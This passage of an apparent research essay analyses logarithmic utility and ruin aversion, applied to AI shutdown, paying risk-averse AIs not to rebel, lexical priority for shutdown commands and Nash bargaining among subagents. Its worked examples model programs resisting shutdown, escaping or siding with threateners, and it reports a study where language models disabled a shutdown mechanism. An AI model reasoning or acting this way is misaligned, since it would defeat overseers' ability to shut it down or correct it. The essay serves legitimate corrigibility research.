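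Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next, for example by assuming the worst possible continuation. If zero is a possible reward and no reward is negative, this gives the same values as treating death as zero. But in the example above, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, while playing safe is worth 1, so the agent takes the risky action even though its rewards have not changed.

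### Choosing the zero point

"Death counts as zero" can mean that dying is the same as having nothing, which gives death a logarithmic utility of minus infinity. It can also mean that death has zero utility, which makes it exactly as good as having one unit, because ln 1 is zero. On this second reading, changing the size of the unit changes how death compares with having a given amount.

Changing the unit doesn't affect the choices of an agent that values the logarithm of a final total. But suppose an agent makes six items a day and adds up the logarithms of its daily output, with nothing added after shutdown. Counted in single items, each day is worth ln 6, about 1.8, so the agent prefers to keep running. Counted in dozens, each day is worth ln 0.5, about −0.7, so it prefers to be off. If the days after shutdown count as days with zero output, each one contributes ln 0, and shutdown is ruin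 in either unit, even for an agent that has already made thousands of items.

Jones's constant removes the dependence on units because it sets how much better life is than death at a known level of consumption. If he measured consumption in dollars, with today's level at $40,000, the constant would be about −4.6 instead of 6. Life at today's consumption would still be 6 units better than extinction, and society would make the same choices.

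## When a ruin-averse agent resists shutdown and when it submits

Suppose that elimination leaves an agent with nothing, and so counts as ruin. Under the ruin-first rule, the agent then resists shutdown only when resisting lowers its total probability of elimination.

Suppose an operator wants to take a ruin-averse program offline for repairs. The program has a 1% chance of never running again if it complies, and a 40% chance of being caught and deleted if it tries to escape to another server, so it complies. If the operator were instead certain to delete the program unless it escaped, and an escape attempt had a 1% chance of success, the program would resist, because resisting would lower its chance of elimination from 100% to 99%.

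In general, let c be the agent's total probability of elimination if it complies and r the probability if it resists. The agent resists when r is less than c and complies when r is greater. If a failed escape always ends in deletion, a successful one has probability s, and an escaped agent still faces a later risk k, then r = 1 − s(1 − k). The agent therefore resists when

s(1 − k) > 1 − c

The left side is its chance of surviving if it resists, and the right side is its chance of surviving if it complies.

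Money does not affect whether the agent resists or submits. The program facing permanent shutdown would refuse a billion dollars to submit, because it would have nothing once it was shut down. It would try to escape even if the operator threatened to take all but one cent of its money for doing so. The program awaiting repairs would stay where it was even if an outsider offered it a trillion dollars to escape.

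A promise can persuade a ruin-averse agent to accept shutdown when money can't, if it makes the agent more likely to survive by complying than by resisting. Suppose the operator offers to store the condemned program's files and restart it next year if it doesn't try to escape. If the program thinks there is a 2% chance of being restarted, it estimates a 98% chance of elimination if it complies and 99% if it tries to escape, so it complies.

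Threats work the same way. Suppose a rival firm threatens to destroy the program's servers unless the program helps it. The program estimates a 3% chance of destruction if it refuses, and a 5% chance that its owner will find out and delete it if it helps, so it refuses. If the risk from refusing rises to 6%, it helps the rival, because it sides with whichever party is more likely to destroy it for disobeying.

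As with other recurring risks, the choice can depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose complying carries a 1% risk of elimination every year, while resisting carries a single 40% risk and then complete safety. The total risk of complying is 39.5% over 50 years and 40.1% over 51, so the agent complies if it plans for 50 years but resists today if it plans for 51.

### What the logarithm adds to an ordinary incentive

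Agents with no special fear of ruin can also have reasons to avoid shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes the difficulty of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The difficulty arises only for agents that know people can switch them off and can influence whether that happens, which excludes MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind.

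In Thornley's First Theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g. It can also try to prevent the press, which lowers that probability, or try to cause it, which raises the probability. Under certain conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome with the button unpressed, and try to cause it if it prefers the outcome with the button pressed. One condition is that the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available. Another is that it plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.

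The Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed. According to the Third Theorem, agents patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence whether it is pressed later, and more patient agents will sacrifice more. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that many agents seem likely to favour preventing shutdown under Thornley's conditions, because they plausibly think they can do more good if they keep running.

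None of this requires logarithmic utility. To see what the logarithm adds, suppose an agent will make 100 items if nobody presses the button, and can lower the chance of a press from 50% to 49% by giving up a fixed share of whatever it makes. The table gives the largest share it would accept.

| Items made if someone presses the button | Agent that maximises expected items | Logarithmic agent with the ruin-first rule |
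|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 0 | 2.0% | anything below 100% |

As with other disasters, an agent with logarithmic utility will give up an extreme amount to avoid shutdown only if pressing the shutdown button would leave it with nothing. An ordinary agent will seek shutdown when it expects to do better that way, but an agent that counts shutdown as ruin never tries to make it more likely.

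In other cases, ruin aversion makes an agent more likely to submit. Suppose the program awaiting repairs has a 99% chance of surviving them and would then make 100 items. If it tries to escape, it has a 60% chance of surviving and would then make 200. An agent that maximises expected items tries to escape, because that gives an expected 120 items rather than 99. The ruin-averse agent stays because it is more likely to survive, however many items it could make after escaping.

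### Agents that ignore the chance of shutdown

Thornley's theorems imply that an agent will rarely be indifferent to when it shuts down. If an ordinary agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, slightly improving the long life gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and slightly improving the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley tries to avoid this by dropping the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent. A POST-agent has preferences between many lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however much better one is. Thornley takes lacking a preference to mean choosing at random.

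The agent still wouldn't decide at random whether to resist shutdown. A competent agent never completely rules out any length of life, so each of its real options is a lottery that gives every possible length some probability. Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give up anything to make one of them more likely. In his example, a wheel decides which flavour of ice cream a customer gets, and a customer with no preference between the flavours wouldn't pay the server a dollar to bias the spin. Likewise, a POST-agent won't give up anything to shift probability between longer and shorter lives, a property Thornley calls Neutrality.

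He illustrates it with an agent that wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and will probably shut down early. If it resists, it loses that paperclip but will probably have time to make two later.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Total if shutdown comes early | 1 (90% chance) | 0 (10% chance) |
| Total if shutdown comes late | 3 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) |
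| Expected total | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a POST-agent allows it. The POST-agent compares the options one row at a time and finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip whenever shutdown comes.

If utility is the logarithm of total paperclips, the agent also allows shutdown, but only because resisting carries a 10% chance of making none. If resisting reduced the total by half a paperclip instead of a whole one, the geometric expectation would be 2.13 for resisting and 1.12 for allowing, so the logarithmic agent would resist. The POST-agent would still allow shutdown.

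With some further conditions, POST implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths of life. Thornley compares this to how you might act if you were certain you couldn't affect your chance of dying at any moment. The ruin-first rule has almost the opposite effect, because it makes the agent ignore everything except the probability of elimination unless its options have equal probabilities of elimination.

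To combine the two, a designer would have to apply the logarithm only to what the agent achieves before shutdown. Giving shutdown itself a utility of minus infinity wouldn't work, because every life that Thornley considers ends in shutdown. All lives of the same length would then score minus infinity, and the agent would have no preferences among them to make it useful.

Thornley's proof that the agent never resists covers situations where resisting has some downside for it. To train such agents, he proposes giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, in environments where they can't remember their earlier choices. He and his co-authors found that this worked well for some simple reinforcement-learning agents.

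### Paying an AI not to rebel

Another approach is to make rebellion a bad gamble. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources and then paying them. If such an AI turned out to have goals its developers didn't intend, it might still prefer a modest salary to a risky attempt to seize power. By contrast, a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would cooperate only if it were paid more than half the universe.

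Forethought recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, and α sets how risk-averse it is. In the main example, α is 0.01. A rebellion has a 50% chance of winning an enormous fortune and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. If the AI cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it x dollars as promised, and a 49% chance that it will get nothing. Since utility can never exceed 1, rebellion is worth at most 0.5, and the AI cooperates if

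0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This holds when x is more than 100 ln 51, or about $393.18, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, $394 equals about 10 cents a day. An AI with an α ten thousand times smaller would need about $3.94 million.

Forethought prefers CARA to CRRA, the family that includes the logarithm, partly because CARA utility has an upper limit, so there isn't always a prize large enough to tempt the AI to rebel. This counts against the logarithm, but not against CRRA functions with a risk-aversion coefficient above 1, which also have an upper limit.

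The second reason applies to the whole CRRA family. A CRRA agent becomes more willing to take a given gamble as it gets richer, so paying it could lead it to take more risks. Consider an even chance of gaining $110 or losing $100. A logarithmic agent refuses this bet if it has less than $1,100 and accepts if it has more. The CARA agent in the example refuses at every level of wealth. CARA is also easier to train for this reason, because a trainer can tell which choice is correct without knowing how much wealth the AI thinks it has.

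Forethought also expects CARA to be more stable when an AI reflects on it. A CRRA agent may reject a single gamble but accept a long series of them, which could lead it to abandon its caution. A CARA agent that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects the whole set.

If having $0 counts as ruin, an agent following the ruin-first rule accepts Forethought's deal for a single cent. Its chance of ending with nothing is 49% if it cooperates and 50% if it rebels. For both agents, payment must be more likely than a successful rebellion, and neither will accept a deal if it is too confident of winning. (A logarithmic agent that keeps something after a failed rebellion faces no ruin here, so a large enough prize would tempt it.)

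The ruin-first agent behaves like a CARA agent whose α has grown without limit, and Forethought warns against making α too high. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. An AI with an α of 0.01 cooperates, but the ruin-first agent steals, and would do so even if it could get only one cent.

### When the catastrophe is the agent's own elimination

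CARA utility is finite at zero, but it falls very steeply below zero. Forethought illustrates this with an AI whose score is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, and whose utility is 1 − e^(−0.01 × score). With 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones, its utility is about minus 485 million. A one-in-100-million chance of that outcome therefore lowers expected utility by about 4.85, while no number of blue paperclips can raise utility above 1. The AI would give up a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid that risk.

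If the chance of the catastrophe falls below about one in 485 million, the AI prefers a gamble with a large enough prize to a guaranteed score of zero, so it looks ruin-fanatical only when the chance is higher.

Forethought argues that such an AI need not seize power to prevent catastrophes, because it cares almost as much about making a catastrophe slightly less bad. In a variant of the original deal, there is also a 20% chance of a catastrophe, the creation of 2,000 red paperclips, which only a successful rebellion would prevent. If the AI rebels, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If it cooperates, the chance is 20%, but this includes a 10.2% chance that the AI has been paid and has used the payment to make 394 blue paperclips. Those paperclips make the catastrophe about 51 times less bad, so the 10.2% chance counts for about as much as a 0.2% chance of the full catastrophe. Adding the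 9.8% chance of a catastrophe without payment gives a total just under 10%, so the AI cooperates by a narrow margin.

The same reasoning limits when the AI would disobey instructions for fear of a catastrophe. If it is 90% sure that it would receive and spend its payment even in a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that make catastrophe up to about 10 times more likely. It would have to be more than 99.9% sure to follow instructions that multiply the risk by 1,000. Forethought accepts that this doesn't fully solve the problem, and advises companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

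The reply assumes that the payment still does some good when the catastrophe happens. Suppose instead that the 20% risk is a risk of the AI's own destruction, and that the AI values only the resources it holds. It has savings, which it loses only if something destroys it. Any payment would disappear with the AI, so cooperating carries a 20% chance of ruin, compared with 10% for rebelling. The ruin-first agent rebels whatever the offer. So would a CARA agent that considered its own destruction as bad as 2,000 red paperclips. But CARA doesn't require an AI to see its destruction that way. In Forethought's original deal, being left with $0 has a utility of zero, only one unit below the maximum.

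The answer changes if the AI values paperclips no matter who makes them. Forethought suggests that a charitable trust could have a legal duty to fulfil reasonable requests from AIs, and such a trust could make paperclips after the AI was gone. Suppose the AI has made none so far. Its chance of ending with none is 49% if it cooperates and 50% if it rebels, whether or not something later destroys it. With logarithmic utility and the ruin-first rule, it cooperates in exchange for a single paperclip, because one paperclip turns an infinite loss into a finite one.

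This arrangement could even persuade an AI to accept guaranteed deletion. If the AI is 99% sure that the trust will make a paperclip afterwards, it complies unless its chance of escaping is above 99%.

Long-term risks also affect the two kinds of agent differently. At any level of wealth, the next $394 gives Forethought's CARA agent about 98% of all the utility it could still gain. So if what it has already spent still counts after a shutdown, the risk that its developer will delete it in fifty years hardly matters to it. A ruin-first agent treats elimination in fifty years as being as bad as elimination tomorrow, so small yearly risks can add up to a reason to rebel now.

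### Does caution about small bets carry over to large ones?

Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so any caution it learns from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor, Maltbie and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, mainly using Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. They trained it to make risk-averse choices at low stakes, then gave it choices at astronomically high stakes that included a safe option called "Cooperate".

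| Training method | Rate of choosing "Cooperate" at high stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2.45% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) | about 65% |
| Tie training | about 67% |
| Direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | about 46% |

The learned caution carried over at least partially across 98 orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. The caution also carried over in part to other goods, such as computing time, lives saved and money for a user, and it did not significantly reduce performance on a test of general knowledge. Steering the models' internal activations was less reliable, working poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama.

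These are large changes, but even with the best method, the model still chose something other than "Cooperate" about a third of the time. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and a model may behave differently when it has a real chance to seize power than when it answers a question about a gamble.

The results are better evidence about large prizes than about ruin. When a prize grows by 98 orders of magnitude, logarithmic utility rises by about 226 units, while CARA utility stays below 1. Learning not to pursue such a prize is different from learning how bad it is to have nothing. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate model to score reasoning about gambles, and it always rated risk-averse reasoning above excessively risk-averse reasoning. A developer who wants caution without ruin-fanaticism would need an AI to learn the difference between the two.

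One of Forethought's proposed training methods shows why infinite disvalue would be hard to teach. During training, the developer pays the AI an amount that depends on its reward, so that each unit of reward adds the same utility. Forethought works out the payments for CARA. For logarithmic utility, a reward of R would have to multiply the AI's wealth by e^(βR), where β is a positive constant. A negative reward would shrink the AI's wealth, but no finite reward would reduce that wealth to zero. The AI would therefore never experience ruin in training, and its later treatment of ruin would depend on how it generalized from its training.

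### Giving the shutdown command infinite priority

Infinite disvalue can also make an AI accept shutdown, if the AI assigns it to disobedience instead of to its own elimination. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* for a robot that learns a person's preferences from their choices. "Non-Archimedean" means that some differences in utility are infinitely larger than others, as in Lehmann's theory.

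The first case is a robot that adds the value of its task to a separate value for shutting down. If the value of shutting down is the same whatever the person says, the robot can't be both useful and willing to shut down on command. For example, a fixed bonus for shutting down gives it a reason to shut down even when the person wants it to continue. So the value of shutting down has to depend on the instruction, and should be good when the person says "shut down" and bad when the person says "don't shut down".

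Assigning a finite value to obeying the shutdown instruction doesn't guarantee that the robot will obey. If obeying is worth 1,000 units and finishing a task is worth 1,001, the robot finishes the task. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank utilities in layers. The robot first compares options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties.

This rule has the same structure as the ruin-first rule, but it can lead to the opposite behaviour. If obeying a command means certain deletion and resisting gives a 1% chance of escape, a robot following this rule obeys, while the ruin-first agent tries to escape. No finite payment would change either one's choice.

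The layered rule may also share the ruin-first rule's rigidity, depending on what takes priority. Benavoli and colleagues use customer service as an example of a decision problem. Suppose handling a refund raises a robot's chance of missing a shutdown command by one in a trillion compared with sitting idle. If the robot's first priority is to minimise the probability of disobedience, it never handles a refund. If the priority begins only when a command arrives, the robot can work normally, but the top layer gives it no reason to leave open the channel through which commands arrive.

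Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would find it hard to learn this priority from data about people's preferences. Any finite set of choices that fits an infinite priority also fits a large enough finite one. A robot that learned a finite priority would disobey if the task were valuable enough.

They suggest that an AI could give its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the same kind of priority over users' requests. Language models have not always done this. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

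## Groups and subagents: a member left with nothing

An agent that gives one goal infinite priority sacrifices its other goals whenever they conflict with it. It could instead assign each goal to a subagent, a part of itself that pursues only that goal, and look for a plan they could all agree on. The standard model of such an agreement scores a plan by multiplying the subagents' gains, so a plan that leaves one subagent with nothing scores zero, however much the others gain.

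### Multiplying the gains

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who can both gain by cooperating but would prefer different agreements. Nash gives having no agreement a utility of zero for each person, so that utilities measure gains. The fair agreement is the one with the highest product of expected gains, provided that the choice must meet four conditions. No other agreement may be better for both people, and if their positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. The choice must also stay the same if agreements they would not have chosen are removed, or if the units of either person's utility change.

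In Nash's barter example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, their total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 14 × 4, or 56.

To see why the conditions lead to a product, we can choose units in which the agreement with the highest product gives each person a gain of 1. No agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of such an agreement into the first one would raise the product above 1. The original set of agreements therefore fits inside a larger, symmetrical set whose gains add up to at most 2, where the fair choice is a gain of 1 each. Removing the added agreements must not change the choice, so it is also the fair choice from the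 original set.

Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, uses the term "geometric rationality" for a group of techniques that tend to maximise the geometric expectation, including Nash bargaining and Kelly betting. In Kelly betting, the expectation is over the results of a bet, while in Nash bargaining, according to *The Geometric Expectation*, it is over which member of the group you are. If you are equally likely to be Bill or Jack, the geometric expectation of the trade is the square root of 60, or about 7.7.

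The members can also have unequal weights. If their weights are w₁ and w₂, adding up to 1, and their expected gains are g₁ and g₂, the group maximises

g₁^w₁ × g₂^w₂

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies this formula to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory acts as a subagent, weighted by how strongly the person believes it. Splitting a subagent into two identical copies that share its weight doesn't change the result, since g^0.2 × g^0.3 = g^0.5.

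### The veto

Suppose one plan gives two members a gain of a million each and a third member nothing, while another gives all three a gain of 0.001. The product of the gains is zero under the first plan and positive under the second, so the group chooses the second. The third member can block the first plan with any positive weight, however small.

A tiny gain is enough to lift the veto of a member with a small weight. If its weight is one in a million, cutting its gain from 1 to a billionth lowers the weighted product by only 0.002%. As with a single logarithmic agent, the extreme behaviour occurs only at exactly zero.

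The veto is closely related to Nash's other conditions. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) proves that requiring every member to gain something can replace the condition that no other agreement is better for every member. The remaining three conditions allow only the product rule and a rule under which the members never agree and always gain nothing. Roth's requirement excludes the second rule.

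His proof supposes that a rule chooses an agreement with positive gains when a better one is available. Changing the units can shrink the better agreement's gains until they equal those of the chosen one. One condition then implies that the choice stays the same, and another implies that it shrinks along with everything else, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't work for an agreement that gives everyone zero, because zero is the same in any units.

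### One prize and two members

Suppose two members with equal weights want the same indivisible prize. It is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and the other gets nothing.

| Plan | First member's expected gain | Second member's expected gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to the first member | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Give it to the second member | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The group prefers the coin flip to either certain award, although one member will end up with nothing whichever way the coin lands. Nash notes that a fair bargain may be an agreement to let chance decide who gains.

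The coin works because the group averages each member's possible gains before taking the logarithm. Writing E for the average over what might happen, and u₁ and u₂ for the members' actual gains, the group maximises

w₁ ln E(u₁) + w₂ ln E(u₂)

With the logarithm outside the expectation, a chance of getting nothing does no special harm, and only an expected gain of zero is ruin. If the group took the logarithm first, it would maximise

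w₁ E(ln u₁) + w₂ E(ln u₂)

With the logarithm inside the expectation, any chance of a member getting nothing counts as ruin, so the coin and both certain awards are all worth minus infinity. A member with a 1% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing has an expected gain of 1. Under the first formula, this is worth the same as a certain gain of 1, but under the second it is infinitely worse.

Under the first formula, a group with unequal weights does best by tossing a weighted coin. If the first member wins with probability q, the group maximises w₁ ln q + w₂ ln(1 − q), and the best q is w₁. A member with a weight of one in a million therefore gets a one-in-a-million chance of the prize.

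The order also determines which axiom of expected utility theory fails. With the logarithm inside the expectation, a ruin-first agent violates continuity. With it outside, the product changes smoothly with the probabilities, so continuity holds even when an outcome leaves a member with nothing. The independence axiom fails instead. It requires that mixing the same third lottery into two others leaves their order unchanged. The group is indifferent between the two certain awards, so independence would make it indifferent between either award and a coin toss between them, but it prefers the coin toss.

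This makes the group's plan unstable unless the group keeps to its original calculation. Once the coin lands, the loser's expected gain is zero, so a group that recalculated would prefer to toss again. If it recalculated after every toss, it would never award the prize.

### Is a chance of the prize enough?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the product rule ignores a risk that people care about. In their example, James has money for charity but is unsure how to compare relieving poverty with helping animals. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, and he gives the two moral views equal weight, the product rule lets him split the money equally, but it ranks tossing a coin and giving everything to one cause just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy to toss the coin.

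They consider the reply that if many donors tossed coins, the total would be split between the causes anyway. But this reply uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a problem of coordination between donors, and they think the uncertainty should be settled first.

The same doubt arises when people divide property. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) consider random allocations hardly appropriate for users of Spliddit, a fair-division website, because the outcome is used only once. They instead maximise the product of the values people actually receive. One user had complained that when three people valued five items equally, the site's earlier method gave one person three items and the others one each. If each item is worth 200 points, that split gives a product of 24 million. Giving two people two items each and the third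 person one item raises the product to 32 million.

### When nobody can satisfy every member

If no plan gives every member something, the product of the members' gains is zero for every plan, so all the plans tie. When the group can choose by lottery and nobody can fall below zero, this happens only if some member gains nothing from any plan. Otherwise, a lottery over all the plans gives everyone a positive expected gain. Without lotteries, ties arise more easily. For example, if three people divide two indivisible items, someone always gets nothing.

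Caragiannis and colleagues break such ties by first finding the largest set of people who can all receive something of value, then maximising the product within that set. Everyone else gets nothing. If there are several largest sets, any of them will do. They show that the resulting allocation still has two attractive properties: nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, and anyone who envies another person's bundle would stop if a single item were removed from it.

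This is close to the ruin-first rule, with the share of members left with nothing in place of the probability of ruin. Suppose each member who would be left with nothing keeps a small amount ε instead. As ε shrinks, the product increasingly favours plans with fewer such members or, if weights are unequal, plans in which such members have the smallest total weight.

### Switching off a subagent

Suppose two subagents share a computer, and each values only the items it makes itself. If both keep running, each makes 40. If the agent switches one off at the start, the other makes 100.

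| Plan | Product of expected gains |
|---|---|
| Keep both running | 1,600 |
| Switch off the second subagent | 0 |
| Toss a coin and switch off the loser | 2,500 |

With the logarithm outside the expectation, the group blocks the shutdown of a named subagent, because that subagent would be certain to get nothing, but favors the same shutdown if a coin flip decides which subagent it will be. The veto therefore doesn't protect subagents from elimination itself. With the logarithm inside, the coin flip gives each subagent a 50% chance of ruin, so the group keeps both running.

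As with a single agent, the result also depends on whether the eliminated subagent ends up with nothing. If the second subagent makes one item before the agent switches it off, and the first then makes 99, the product is 99. That is far worse than keeping both, but better than a plan in which each makes 9.

The veto also works only if the group keeps counting subagents it has switched off. If two subagents gain 10 each and a third is switched off and gets nothing, the product of all three gains is zero, but the product of the two survivors' gains is 100. A group that counted only the survivors could therefore avoid any veto by deleting the subagents that objected.

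Shutting down the whole agent creates a different conflict. When an operator orders a shutdown, one subagent might want only to obey and another only to finish a task, so each gets nothing if the other gets its way. If they have equal weight, the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to obey. Even if the obedient subagent has 99% of the weight, the agent disobeys 1% of the time. The layered rule that Benavoli and colleagues propose would make it obey every time.

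The answer may change if the agent decides several questions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to help the homeless or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters most, and common-sense morality, on which not killing matters most.

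| Jenny's choice | Utilitarian value | Common-sense value |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny applies the product rule to the two questions separately, she tosses a coin for each. Each theory's expected gain over its fallback of −10 is then 10, so the product is 100. If she applies the rule to both questions together, she follows each theory on the question that matters more under that theory. Each then gains 19, and the product is 361. Similarly, one subagent might get the agent to always obey shutdown orders in exchange for letting the other subagent make most of the remaining decisions.

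Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this dependence on how Jenny divides up her decisions as a serious problem, because nobody can consider every decision at once. Partly for this reason, they tentatively prefer one version of the standard approach, which averages the theories' values instead of multiplying them.

### Where to set zero

In a negotiation between two people, each person's zero is what they get if talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories bargain only in a metaphorical sense, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to reach a deal. They suggest several possible zeros, such as the value each theory assigns to doing nothing, or the lowest value it assigns to any available option.

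The choice matters a great deal. In another example, Abdullah must choose between grant applications and is unsure whether only humans matter morally.

| Proposal | Value if all sentient animals matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that harms rats | −50 | 0 |

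Suppose the two views have equal weight, and each view's gains are measured from a baseline, the lowest value available under that view. Without the migraine proposal, the baselines are 10 and 0. Cash transfers then give the first view no gain and leaflets give the second none, so both score zero, and disease eradication wins with 5 × 9 = 45. Adding the migraine proposal lowers the first view's baseline to −50. Cash transfers now score 60 × 10 = 600, while disease eradication scores 65 × 9 = 585. Adding a proposal that Abdullah would never fund therefore removes the veto on cash transfers and makes them the best choice.

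Greaves and Cotton-Barratt remedy this by ignoring any option that is worse than another on one view and no better on the other. This excludes the migraine proposal when setting zero, so disease eradication wins whether or not anyone submits that proposal.

A badly placed zero can also let an unlikely theory determine the choice. Suppose a theory with a weight of 99% assigns gains of 1,001 to one option and 1,000 to another, while a theory with a weight of 1% assigns 0 and 1. The product rule selects the second option with certainty. This reduces the gain under the likelier theory by only 0.1%, whereas each percentage point of probability given to the first option would reduce the gain under the unlikely theory by 1% of its full value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the product rule is somewhat more resistant to this kind of fanaticism than averaging, but not immune to it.

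### Losses and false claims

Multiplying the members' gains gives absurd results when members can lose. Losses of 3 and 4 have a product of 12, while gains of 2 and 3 have a product of only 6. Nash avoids this by considering only cases in which both people could gain, and by looking for the highest product among agreements that leave neither worse off. This works when the members can walk away. If a disaster will hurt everyone whatever they do, they need to set the zero point below the worst outcome before they can compare their options by multiplying.

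One reader of *The Geometric Expectation* raised this problem, and another replied that if utility has a lower bound, adding a constant can make it positive everywhere. But the best choice depends on the constant. For example, a plan that gives two members gains of 9 and 2 has a higher product than a plan that gives them 4 and 4 (18 versus 16). Subtracting 1 from every gain changes the products to 8 and 9, which reverses the order. Subtracting 2 instead means the first plan leaves a member with nothing.

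A member can also profit by exaggerating what it would get without an agreement. Suppose two members are dividing 100 units, and each would get nothing if they disagreed. The product rule gives them 50 each. If the first falsely claims that it could get 40 on its own, the rule maximises (x − 40)(100 − x), where x is the first member's share, and gives it 70. If both claim 60, no division can give both what they claim, and they reach no agreement.

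A member gains nothing by exaggerating how much it values everything, because multiplying all its utilities by 10 leaves the choice unchanged. Nash's theory also rules out false claims by assuming that each person fully knows the other's preferences. That assumption may be reasonable for an agent that can inspect its own subagents, but not for one that relies on their reports.

Even an honest member can gain by making disagreement worse for the other. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends his theory to situations where threats can play a role. In the example above, if the first member can credibly threaten to cost the second 40 units unless they agree, the rule maximises x(140 − x) and again gives the first member 70. A subagent able to sabotage another's work could therefore claim a larger share without lying.

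## Truncated logarithmic utility

The simplest way to make ruin finitely bad is to stop the logarithm from falling below a chosen point. An agent with truncated log utility has a floor f, some positive amount of resources, and values anything less than f as if it were f:

u(x) = ln max(x, f)

Above the floor f, the function is ordinary logarithmic utility. At or below f, utility stays at ln f, so an agent with a floor of one cent gives ruin a utility of ln 0.01, or about −4.6.

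The continuity axiom then holds again. If A is better than B and B is better than C, all three utilities are finite, and a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B when the chance of A is

(u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C))

This fraction is always strictly between 0 and 1. With a floor of one cent, a gamble with a 25% chance of a million dollars and a 75% chance of ruin is exactly as good as one dollar for certain.

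The agent can also rank options that all carry some chance of ruin. If an option has a probability p of ruin and an expected utility of m given survival, its value is (1 − p)m + p ln f, where f is the amount left after ruin. The ruin-first rule came from letting f shrink towards zero in this formula. Here f stays fixed, so a large enough gain can outweigh a higher chance of ruin.

### The floor sets the price of survival

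Ruin costs an agent with wealth W exactly ln(W/f) units of utility. Suppose a gamble doubles the agent's wealth but carries a probability p of ruin. The agent accepts when

(1 − p) ln 2W + p ln f > ln W

Rearranging this gives the largest chance of ruin it will accept:

p = ln 2 / ln(2W/f)

The table shows this limit for an agent with a million dollars.

| Floor in dollars | Largest chance of ruin accepted to double $1 million |
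|---|---|
| 500,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | 3.6% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.0% |
| 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.1% |
| 10 to the power −301,024 | 0.0001% |

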